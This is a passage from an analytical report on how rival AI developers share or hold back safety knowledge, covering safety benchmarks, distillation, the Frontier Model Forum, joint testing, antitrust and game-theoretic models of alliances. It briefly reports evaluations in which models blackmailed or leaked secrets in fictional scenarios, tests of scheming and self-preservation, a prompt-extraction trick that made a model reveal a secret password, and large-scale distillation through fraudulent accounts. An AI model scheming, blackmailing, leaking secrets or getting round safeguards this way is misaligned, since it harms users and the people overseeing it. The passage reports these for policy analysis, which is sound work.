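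One item from a widely used bias test helps explain the overlap. The model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, so a better reasoner would score higher without being less prejudiced.

Scores on tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests did not track capability. This may be partly due to how researchers graded the tests. Tests in which another AI model marked free-form answers tended to rank models similarly, whatever they were meant to measure. A multiple-choice refusal test gave rankings closer to those of other multiple-choice tests.

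Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, gave eight safety tests to as many as 192 models and found three separate traits behind the scores, which suggests that safety is not a single quality either. How strictly a model refused requests was almost unrelated to how truthful it was. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a rival that copied a method for strict refusals might make a product its customers liked less.

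The overlap also depends on how researchers score a test. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. In one test, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether each record is unsafe. Models that did better on a general knowledge test were more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.71), but hardly better at recognizing safe records (0.16). In fictional scenarios that gave a model a reason to blackmail someone or leak secrets, models with higher knowledge scores did so somewhat more often.

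That last result comes from only 21 models, and small samples can be unreliable. Among Wang and colleagues' first seven models, two of the safety measures seemed to conflict strongly, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18 models.

These studies provide weaker evidence about leaks than they seem to, because they compare finished models. A high correlation means that a developer can raise its safety score by building a stronger model, but a company worried about its partner needs to know whether learning how to make a model safer would help the partner build a stronger one. The best way to find out is to train the same model with and without a safety method and compare what the two versions can do.

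### Safety work with little capability value

Tests for dangerous biology knowledge show how different those two questions are. They had the strongest link to capability of any safety test in the table, because a model that knows more biology in general also knows more dangerous biology. But learning to write and mark such a test teaches a company almost nothing about building a stronger model. The test mainly helps a developer decide what to remove from a model or teach it to refuse.

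Sharing a model's scores reveals more to a rival than sharing the test. If hazardous knowledge rises so closely with general capability, a rival that sees an unreleased model's score can estimate how capable the model is, unless its developer has removed that knowledge. The estimate would be rougher for frontier models, which differ less from each other than the mostly small and medium-sized models that Ren and colleagues compared. A developer could avoid the problem by telling its partner only whether the model passed.

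This work may be unsafe to share with some parties even though it has little commercial value. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers cooperation between states such as the United States and China, and warns that tests for chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities can expose information important to national security. Two companies in the same country could limit this danger by letting only a few approved staff see the test questions. Companies in rival countries might find such tests among the hardest things to share, even though neither would gain a better product from them.

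Some methods for changing a model's behaviour also appear to add little to its capabilities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding artificially written text to the material from which a model first learns, to make it better aligned, and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The paper also discusses the "safety tax", the capability and effort that a developer gives up to make a model safer. A rival that learned this method would get a safer model with a low safety tax, but not a more capable one.

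An alignment method that adds nothing to a model's capabilities might still get the model to market sooner. A developer that has a powerful model but doesn't trust it enough to release it would gain a good deal from a partner's method. The private benefit would come from selling capability the developer already has.

Some researchers think that the most important safety work will need the strongest models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe this argument in *Against racing to AGI*, though they oppose the race that its supporters use it to justify. Findings from weaker models may not apply to stronger ones, and very capable models may do much of the alignment research themselves. If so, partners would often need access to each other's best systems. They might also learn how to make a model good at research, which would be as useful for building stronger models as for making them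 safe.

### Publications and new employees

An alliance is responsible only for what a rival would not have learned without it. Developers publish much of their safety research, so their competitors can read it without giving anything in return.

In May 2026, for example, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas could nearly eliminate the model's own misbehaviour in one test made up of fictional dilemmas. They also found that training a model directly on cases like those in the test raised its score but did not improve its behaviour in separate audits. A rival that read this could copy the first method and skip the second.

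A paper seldom includes everything needed to reproduce its results. It may leave out some of the data, the settings tried first, or the signs experienced researchers use to recognize that training is going wrong. In an alliance, a rival could ask for these details. But its researchers could also work them out themselves with enough computing power and time, and frontier developers have the background to do so.

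Publishing a method also makes it available to all competitors. If one developer explains it privately to another, the partner gets ahead of everyone else who would have used it, but that advantage starts to disappear once the method is published.

New employees bring know-how that papers leave out. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences, left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021, which later trained its own models from human feedback. The technique and people who had practised it reached a new competitor without an alliance.

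Companies now pay a great deal for such people. Felstead cites a 2025 Bloomberg report that Meta hired Ruoming Pang from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million. The package presumably reflected Pang's ability as well as any knowledge of how Apple built its models, so it is only a rough sign of what that knowledge was worth. Developers in California can do little to stop their staff from leaving for a competitor, because the state does not enforce most non-compete agreements.

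Employees who move to a rival are not allowed to take trade secrets with them, but they keep the general skills that Steinhilber called residuals. Their knowledge also goes out of date. Someone who left a developer a year ago may know why an old model was good but nothing about the next one. An alliance could keep a partner informed for as long as it lasted.

### Distillation

A company can also learn from a rival's model by training its own model on that model's answers, a method called distillation. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output for training competing models, but anyone who can use a model can collect its answers.

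AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports the results of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba. Once they had the answers, they could reuse them without going back to OpenAI.

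Companies have allegedly done this on a far larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One of them, DeepSeek, allegedly had Claude grade answers against set criteria. Such grades can replace human ratings in training, so a rival can copy a model's judgement as well as its answers.

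Anthropic later made a similar accusation against Alibaba. According to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 think-tank report, the four companies accounted for at least 44.8 million exchanges in total.

It is less clear how much distillation helps. In a joint advisory, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and said it had made their work much faster and cheaper. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it doesn't remove the need for advanced chips.

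SCSP compares the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines many tests. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to about nine by November 2025. The agencies say the campaigns had begun by late 2024, so the gap grew while the companies were allegedly distilling heavily. This suggests distillation was not enough to keep them level with the leaders, though they might have fallen further behind without it. SCSP notes that the scores cannot be used to separate the effect of distillation from that of the companies' own research.

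The learning goes both ways. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. Because anyone may download these models, the American developers can learn from a rival without disguising who they are.

### What would an alliance add?

Testing a released model gives a partner little that it could not get by distillation except easier access, which may still be valuable. Anthropic looks for distillation by watching for huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at one narrow ability. Many safety tests produce similar traffic, since a tester may try thousands of versions of one request to find the few that defeat a safeguard. A developer that wants its partner to test thoroughly would have to let this traffic through.

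After that, it would depend largely on the partner's promise not to train on the answers. Anthropic has found that companies set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for security researchers, among other routes. A developer could reduce the risk by running the partner's tests itself and returning only the scores, but then the partner could not follow up a strange answer with a new question.

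Access to an unreleased model gives a partner a head start. When Anthropic released a new model during one alleged campaign, the Chinese developer MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If a competitor can start that quickly after a launch, a partner that misused eight weeks of testing before the launch would be about eight weeks ahead of that competitor. That could matter a great deal in an industry where a model may lead for only a few months. But the partner would still have only the model's answers, not the method used to produce them.

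A partner would gain most from an alliance in which the two companies' researchers can explain to each other why they chose one method over another, which results they do not trust and what they plan to try next. A rival can hire a few people with this knowledge, but an alliance gives it access to many more, including those who would never change employers. The alliance may also show the rival whom to hire. Oxley and Sampson listed the names of good people among the things that leak from almost any research alliance, and a researcher who solves a hard problem in front of a competitor's staff may soon receive an offer.

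## What have AI developers shared, and what have they held back?

Frontier developers have told each other a good deal about how people attack and misuse their models, and two of them have tested each other's models. They do not appear to have exchanged unreleased models or private training methods. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves or from an organization they support, so failed or one-sided exchanges would be easy to miss.

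### The Frontier Model Forum

The main channel for sharing is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that began in July 2023. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it had spent the previous year working out the scope and the legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

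- Vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt a model's training data.
- Threats, such as signs that somebody is trying to break into a model, and how.
- Capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

The Forum had already tried some briefings. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum alerted researchers at the other companies. This was a cautious start, because Anthropic and OpenAI were making the information public anyway.

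In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, questions about biology or computer security that could come from a researcher or an attacker.

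Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for certain purposes. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine, such as detecting threats, testing models and repairing safeguards. Another is developing models safely, which can include generating artificial training data to close a known safety gap. That data may go into training a commercial model, so even information with a strict label can improve a member's product.

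The three categories don't include methods for aligning models. A member that found a better way to train a model to be honest could probably share the method as a safety protocol, but nothing in the published description suggests that it would have to.

Outsiders know little about how the agreement works. One writer, in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, complained that the full text was not public, so it was impossible to find out how, or whether, anyone would enforce it. Felstead also found very few public details. The Forum says that the sharing has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but its published updates don't name any of these improvements, give the number of exchanges, or identify the companies that contributed most.

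Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could publish how many reports each member has sent and received without revealing their contents. Without such figures, we can't tell whether six companies are trading information or one or two are supplying the rest.

### Sharing against copying

In April 2026 three members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, said they were using the Forum to share methods for detecting distillation by Chinese companies, along with information about customers who had broken their terms of service, according to the commentary *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg. This was a new use for the Forum.

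The three companies had good reason to cooperate on this. A Chinese developer that Anthropic has blocked can turn to OpenAI or Google next, and if it builds a stronger model, all three face a stronger competitor. The Forum's director also presents distillation as a safety problem. He told a congressional subcommittee in June that a copied model can gain the original's capabilities without its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

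This sharing still carried some risk, because a company that knows how its rival detects distillation is better able to avoid detection. The three were apparently more worried about outsiders copying their models than about each other. But sharing served both safety and profit here, so this case is weak evidence that rivals would share for safety alone.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

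The most detailed public record of joint safety work between rivals comes from a pilot in the summer of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

OpenAI tested Anthropic's models through the public API, which paying customers' software uses to send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models, because these would have blocked many of the test prompts. The testers therefore had slightly more access than customers, but only to models that customers could already use. The tests did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August.

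OpenAI reported these results for Claude:

| What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| Keeping a password or phrase secret from a user | As well as o3, or slightly better |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Worse than o3 and o4-mini overall, though level with o3 in one scenario after OpenAI allowed for grading errors |
| Avoiding false statements | Refused to answer as many as 70% of questions, and had low accuracy on the rest |
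| Avoiding deceptive behaviour, or "scheming" | Sonnet 4 was among the best, but Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering |

The examples are more useful to an engineer than the scores. In one, OpenAI gave Opus 4 a password to keep secret and then told it to repeat all its instructions. Opus 4 correctly identified this as a trick in its written reasoning, but then included the password when explaining to the user why it would not grant access. An engineer at Anthropic could learn from this that recognizing the attack was not the model's main difficulty in that case.

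The comparisons between companies are less reliable. For one test of how models handle conflicting instructions, OpenAI's testers developed prompts by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, then gave Claude the same prompts. Claude did better than o3, but it may have had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for. OpenAI warned readers against drawing sweeping conclusions.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in simulated situations for misuse, flattery, sabotage and self-preservation. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

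The results for o4-mini are a good argument for this kind of exchange. The model outperformed Claude on OpenAI's jailbreak tests, yet Anthropic found it too willing to help with harmful requests. A company that uses only its own tests can easily miss a weakness those tests weren't designed to find.

However, OpenAI learned less than one might expect. It wrote that the problems Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, but it valued some tests on subjects it had not concentrated on, including whistleblowing and a category Anthropic called "bizarre behavior".

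Neither company needed to explain how it had trained its models or hand over its full set of tests. But each could in principle see the other's prompts as they arrived, and so could learn something about how its rival tests models.

The pilot does not seem to have become a regular arrangement. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that the companies had come close to a new agreement even before that year's cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's technology. A year after the pilot, both were evidently still interested but had not settled the terms.

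### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's commercial access

Shortly after the tests ended, and before either company published its results, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, dates the announcement to 1 August and writes that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to test GPT-5 before its launch. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* explains that Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from reverse-engineering its models or using them to develop competing products.

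OpenAI connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on programming, creative writing, and responses to prompts about child sexual abuse, self-harm and defamation. These comparisons helped OpenAI adjust its models, according to a WIRED article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*.

Hannah Wong, OpenAI's chief communications officer, said that testing competitors' models was standard in the industry. She called Anthropic's decision disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic replied that OpenAI would keep its access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations".

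Despite the dispute, both companies published the results of their joint project on schedule later that month. According to the news page of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said that the cut-off was unrelated to the pilot and that he expected competition to remain fierce. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to have access to Claude in the future too.

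A developer can withdraw commercial access from a rival and continue to work with it on safety. But it is hard to separate commercial use from safety work by purpose. OpenAI said it had been benchmarking, which means comparing how models perform. If Claude gave a better answer than GPT-5 to a prompt about self-harm, OpenAI could use that answer to make GPT-5, a competing product, safer.

Anthropic can see which account sends Claude a prompt, but not what OpenAI does with the answer. Limiting access to a named safety team is easier than limiting how the answers are used. OpenAI would still have to keep that team from sharing what it learned from Claude with product engineers, and Anthropic would have little way of checking whether OpenAI had done so.

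### Joint papers

Researchers at rival developers also write papers together. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published one on training from human preferences. More recent joint papers mostly describe attacks on models or make general recommendations.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), a team mostly from Google DeepMind showed that an ordinary customer could recover one layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. One co-author worked at OpenAI. The team told OpenAI about the weakness before publishing, and OpenAI changed its API to make the attack harder. The team had also worked out the width of a newer model, which is a clue to its overall size. At OpenAI's request, they left that number out of the paper, though the researchers at Google DeepMind still knew it.

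*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as academics and independent researchers. They argue that people can often catch a model planning to misbehave by reading its written reasoning, and that developers should avoid training methods that make this reasoning less informative. They could agree on this without revealing how their companies train models to reason.

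For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and similar tricks, and defeated most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Outsiders could already study or use these defences, so no company had to reveal a secret safeguard to its competitors.

Joint papers can also reflect friendships more than company policy. *The Attacker Moves Second* has Milad Nasr at OpenAI and Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic among its lead authors. The two had been colleagues at Google DeepMind and had worked together on the 2024 paper. Their employers had to permit the later paper but may not have had to arrange the collaboration.

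### A standards body

Cooperation became more public in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to restrain work on the most advanced systems until researchers understood the dangers better. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported it. President Trump dismissed fears that AI could threaten human survival as a hoax.

Three days after the essay, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) notes that neither of the other companies immediately responded to requests for comment. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work included creating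 a body to set standards.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first wanted federal oversight, then decided to model their own body on FINRA, through which the American securities industry regulates its brokers. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

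A standards body would suit companies that want to cooperate without teaching each other much. They can agree on what a model must not do and let each developer choose how to comply, just as chip makers agreed on wafer carriers without revealing how they made their chips. Writing a demanding standard may be harder, because the companies would need some idea of what each other's newest models can do.

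### Security, cost and publicity

Security is clearly one reason developers don't share more. The Forum plans to distribute tools it considers too dangerous to publish, and a private channel is a reasonable way to do this. But security less easily explains what members hold back from each other. They may doubt each other's defences, since giving a partner access to an unreleased model gives thieves another way to steal it. This is plausible, but neither the Forum nor the companies have given this reason in their public accounts.

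Cost seems to be a smaller obstacle. OpenAI found Anthropic's models straightforward to test, although it thought shared software and more standardized tests would make the work easier. The legal work probably took longer than the engineering, since the Forum needed a year to define its agreement. Legal work could delay an exchange, but companies that spend billions of dollars on training models can afford to test a competitor's.

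The Forum gives a more practical reason for keeping its agreement narrow. It wants to connect the people fixing a particular problem and spare them information they cannot use. An engineer trying to block a new jailbreak may have no use for a rival's wider research, but a narrow agreement would also suit a company that wanted to keep its other research to itself.

Companies may also worry about publicity. The writer who complained about the Forum's unpublished agreement thought a developer's lawyers and press officers might let it share some research on extreme risks with rivals but not with the public. If so, companies might be sharing more with each other than the public record suggests. In the pilot, OpenAI agreed to publish criticism of its own models, but by then it had launched GPT-5 and could point to improvements.

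### Is competition law the obstacle?

The companies have spoken most openly about antitrust law. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators which kinds of safety coordination the law allowed. In June 2026, Meserole asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export controls, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. Regulators might be suspicious if competitors shared information about which customers to refuse, even for a good reason.

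Felstead writes that joint safety work could raise antitrust concerns if competitors agree to produce less, fix prices, divide up markets or exchange commercially sensitive information. Until 2024, American regulators had joint guidelines that acknowledged the benefits of some collaboration between competitors. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter companies even from lawful joint work. Felstead proposes either new legislation modelled on existing rules for information sharing and joint research, or clearer guidance from regulators.

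Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to take their data. By September 2026 the proposal had become part of an annual defence bill, although Claims Journal wrote that no AI proposal was likely to pass that year.

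However, Lehane said that OpenAI did not think the three companies needed an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. This weakens the argument that antitrust law stops them from doing so, at least for the work they were then discussing. OpenAI's lawyers may simply have become more confident, and the other two companies may not agree.

How much antitrust law matters probably depends on the kind of cooperation. An agreement to pause development would be a promise by competitors to produce less, which is close to what the law exists to prevent. Testing a rival's released model is much less likely to cause legal trouble, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without a new exemption. The legal risk of exchanging methods that make models safer is somewhere in between.

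Antitrust law also can't explain why developers leave useful details out of their published papers. It deals mainly with private arrangements between competitors, and a paper that anyone can read gives no competitor a special advantage. A company that omits its training data or failed experiments must have another reason, such as saving time, preventing misuse or keeping rivals from copying the work.

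### Fear of leaks

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum warned that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants think it will expose them to "regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage, or legal liability". It also warned that companies would limit what they said if sharing could trigger a duty to report to regulators. The Forum did not say which fear was strongest.

The terms of the exchanges suggest that fear of helping a competitor is a major reason developers hold information back. The Forum's rules protect intellectual property and restrict members to safety and security uses. OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid using Claude to build a rival product, and Anthropic enforced them against OpenAI while working with its safety researchers.

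The developers' choices about what to share also fit this explanation. They have been most open about jailbreaks, attackers and companies that copy models, where a rival's gain does them little harm. They have revealed much less about how they train models, which a competitor could use in its next product. Security and legal concerns may each explain part of this pattern, but neither explains as much of it as this account does.

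It is still hard to tell whether developers withhold information because they fear leaks or because they fear the law, since both fears often concern the same information. For example, a developer wants to keep an unreleased model's capabilities secret from competitors, and an antitrust lawyer would also advise it not to share them because they are commercially sensitive. The developer can then truthfully cite the law without deciding whether it would share the information if the law allowed it.

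## Does the theory predict that joint AI safety work will break down?

Joint safety work between rival AI developers looks fragile in the light of the model by Khanna and colleagues. The argument for expecting a breakdown has four steps:

1. Safety is a small part of each developer's business, so an alliance on safety has a low relative scope.
2. Some of what a partner learns in safety work also helps it build stronger models.
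3. Private benefits are therefore larger than common benefits.
4. Partners in that position will race, withhold knowledge or leave.

This explains fairly well why developers hold knowledge back. It is less convincing as a reason to think they will stop working together.

### Is safety a small part of the business?

Judging by computing power, safety is a small part of Anthropic's AI research. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes figures on how it divides the computing power it uses for this research. About 6 per cent went to safety in a sample week in July, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report. The share was 12 per cent for research that AI carried out itself.

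These figures probably understate the effort put into safety. Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that the company left out the computing power for its safety classifiers, and that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model. A company could put a fifth of its researchers on safety and still report figures like these.

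But relative scope is the share of a firm's markets that an alliance covers, which computing power doesn't measure. A developer uses its safety methods in nearly every model it sells, whether the customers are programmers, banks or schools. Joint safety work may therefore be a small part of what a developer does and still affect almost all its markets. By Khanna and colleagues' measure, the relative scope of that work could be close to 1, which would leave the developer little opportunity for private benefits.

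Even a high relative scope does little to stop a rival developer from using what it learned to build a competing model, which is a private benefit under Khanna's broader definition. The argument that joint safety work will break down therefore doesn't need its claim about scope, but without that claim it depends heavily on how much the leaked knowledge is worth.

### How much is the leaked knowledge worth?

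Training from human feedback showed that safety work can produce valuable insights for improving AI capabilities. A more recent sign comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In autumn 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR access to confidential evidence but kept the right to remove it from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

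Anthropic was willing to show this evidence to an outsider that doesn't sell models, but objected to letting competitors read it. However, a study of how AI speeds up research is bound to contain details of that research, while a test for dangerous biology knowledge need not. The redactions are good evidence that some safety work exposes valuable knowledge, but we can't tell from them how much does.

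Developers also make exceptions. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of the company's pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so a lower figure is better. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and promise not to cross each one until they could better understand and monitor their models.

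Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that developers rarely share such data and called the disclosure "responding in kind".

A rival can tell from a loss curve how fast a company is improving, but not how it does so. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave up about the same kind of information, and they also gave it to every other developer without requiring anything in return.

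### When would the weaker learner take part?

The third step of the argument compares private benefits with common ones. An illustrative example, with invented figures, shows why that comparison isn't enough.

Suppose developers A and B each gain *c* in safety by working together. A also gains insight into capabilities worth 40, and B gains insight worth 10. Because they compete, each loses an amount equal to half the value of its rival's insight.

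| | Safety gain | Insight absorbed | Loss from rival's insight | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | *c* | 40 | 5 | *c* + 35 |
| Developer B | *c* | 10 | 20 | *c* − 10 |

A would take part even if the safety work achieved nothing. B will join only if *c* is at least 10.

If B could get 6 in safety just by reading what A publishes, joining would add only *c* − 6 to B's safety. B's net gain would then be *c* − 16, so *c* would have to be at least 16 for B not to lose by joining.

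B's difficulty comes from the gap between what the two developers absorb. If both absorbed insight worth 40, each would gain 40 and lose 20. Nearly all the benefits would be private, yet both would join even if *c* were zero. Arora and colleagues reached a similar result for outside options.

The result also depends on how closely the developers compete. If each lost everything its rival gained, B would need a *c* of at least 30, before allowing for anything it could read for free. If each lost only a quarter of what its rival gained, B would break even without any safety gain.

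A could also limit its own learning, as Cisco and Intel did. If a firewall cut what A absorbed from 40 to 20, B's loss would fall to 10, and B would join for any safety gain beyond what it could get from A's publications. A would still gain *c* + 15.

### Would either partner leave?

Unlike the leader in the 1998 model, A would lose little by staying. A can use what it has learned in its next model while the joint work continues, and another round of tests costs little compared with training a model. As long as the work still produces something new, A is better off staying.

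Arora and colleagues' model of rival benefits also applies only in part, because developers that test each other's AI models have no joint profit to divide, and neither has to leave the collaboration before it can use what it has learned.

B has a better reason to leave, but leaving won't undo its loss, because A keeps the insight. Arora and colleagues allow for a case like this, in which sharing leaves one firm worse off than if it had never shared. A developer that foresees this loss will therefore protect itself at the start, by staying out or by deciding what it won't reveal.

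The theory gives more reason to expect partners to cooperate narrowly and guardedly than to leave suddenly. This fits the public record, in which developers share much more about attacks on their models than about training. A safety alliance might never visibly break down, because the partners could keep meeting for years while telling each other very little.

### Safety gains that reach outsiders

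Nypro and Vistakon would have kept the profit from their contact lenses, but AI developers can't keep the benefits of safety to themselves in the same way. If B teaches A how to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, the people who would have been attacked benefit too. So do other developers, which might have faced public anger or new restrictions after an attack.

Safety methods also spread through publication. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was founded partly so that other companies could adopt the safety techniques it published.

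This makes an alliance harder to form, because a developer can stay outside and still enjoy some of the benefits. It also makes an alliance harder to hold together. A developer that leaves keeps the methods it has learned and still benefits from its former partner's models being safer. In Khanna and colleagues' model, a firm has a reason to stay only if there are benefits still to come. New AI models will probably keep creating new safety problems, so there should usually be more to gain from staying.

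On the other hand, a breakdown would do less harm. Nypro and Vistakon might have had no lens to sell if they had parted too early, whereas two AI developers that part can still use the methods they have already exchanged. Either could also publish what it would have told the other, since it benefits when a rival's models are less likely to cause an accident.

However, a developer that expects to learn more than its partner could gain by publishing less. In the example, suppose *c* is 12. If A publishes nothing, B joins and gains 2, while A gains 47. If A publishes work that gives B 6 for free, B stays out and A loses the 47. Publishing less would harm the public if other developers relied on that work.

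Competition over safety can also discourage companies from sharing safety methods. Amodei wants companies to compete to be safer, which he calls a "race to the top". If customers prefer the safer model, a good safety method is also a private advantage, and a developer that explains it to a rival may lose sales.

Amodei thinks competition spreads good practices anyway. He says that when people chose Anthropic because of something responsible it did, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies almost always became much more interested in doing the same. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and it is more plausible for practices that outsiders can see, such as publishing a risk report, than for a training method that a rival couldn't use without an explanation.

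### Faster learning

General Motors took years to use what it saw at NUMMI because so much of it was know-how. AI developers also have know-how, but much of what they exchange can be code, data and settings, which a rival may be able to use almost immediately.

AI systems can speed this up further. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the test fifteen months later. A partner in joint work could ask for code and data that published papers leave out.

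AI can also help a developer build on what it receives. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, where "led" means that Claude did most of a task under human supervision. According to IT之家, the figure had been below 1 per cent in February. About 30,000 AI agents did research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

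The 26 per cent is a rough estimate. IT之家 says Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and other internal documents, had Claude investigate how the company carried them out, and used a separate Claude model to rate how much of the work AI had done. The figure also covers Anthropic's own research, so it doesn't directly measure how well Claude learns from a rival. But a company with thousands of agents could have some of them test a partner's suggestion the same day it heard it.

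If AI doubled what both developers absorbed in the example, A would absorb 80 and B 20. B's net gain would fall to *c* − 20, so the safety gain it needed would also double. B would be better off only if AI improved its learning much more than A's. That could happen, but the developer with the best models and the most computing power will probably get the most help from AI.

AI may make each secret easier to absorb but also less valuable. If B's agents would have found the same insight by themselves within a few weeks, A loses little by revealing it. These effects work in opposite directions, and we don't know which is larger.

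Faster learning also weakens the leader's reason to leave, because the leader hardly has to wait for its partner to catch up if both can learn a lesson in days. Fast learning is therefore a stronger reason to withhold knowledge at the start than to leave halfway through.

AI agents might make some joint work safer, because a developer can delete an agent's records after a test, while an engineer can't unlearn a partner's method. Deletion protects the partner only if nobody has copied the records or used them to train a model, and the partner would need some way to check this.

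### More than two partners

Most research on learning races concerns pairs of firms, but the Frontier Model Forum has six members. Zeng and Chen's *Achieving cooperation in multiparty alliances* (2003) treats an alliance of several firms as a social dilemma. A partner may earn more by contributing nothing, but the alliance fails if every partner does that.

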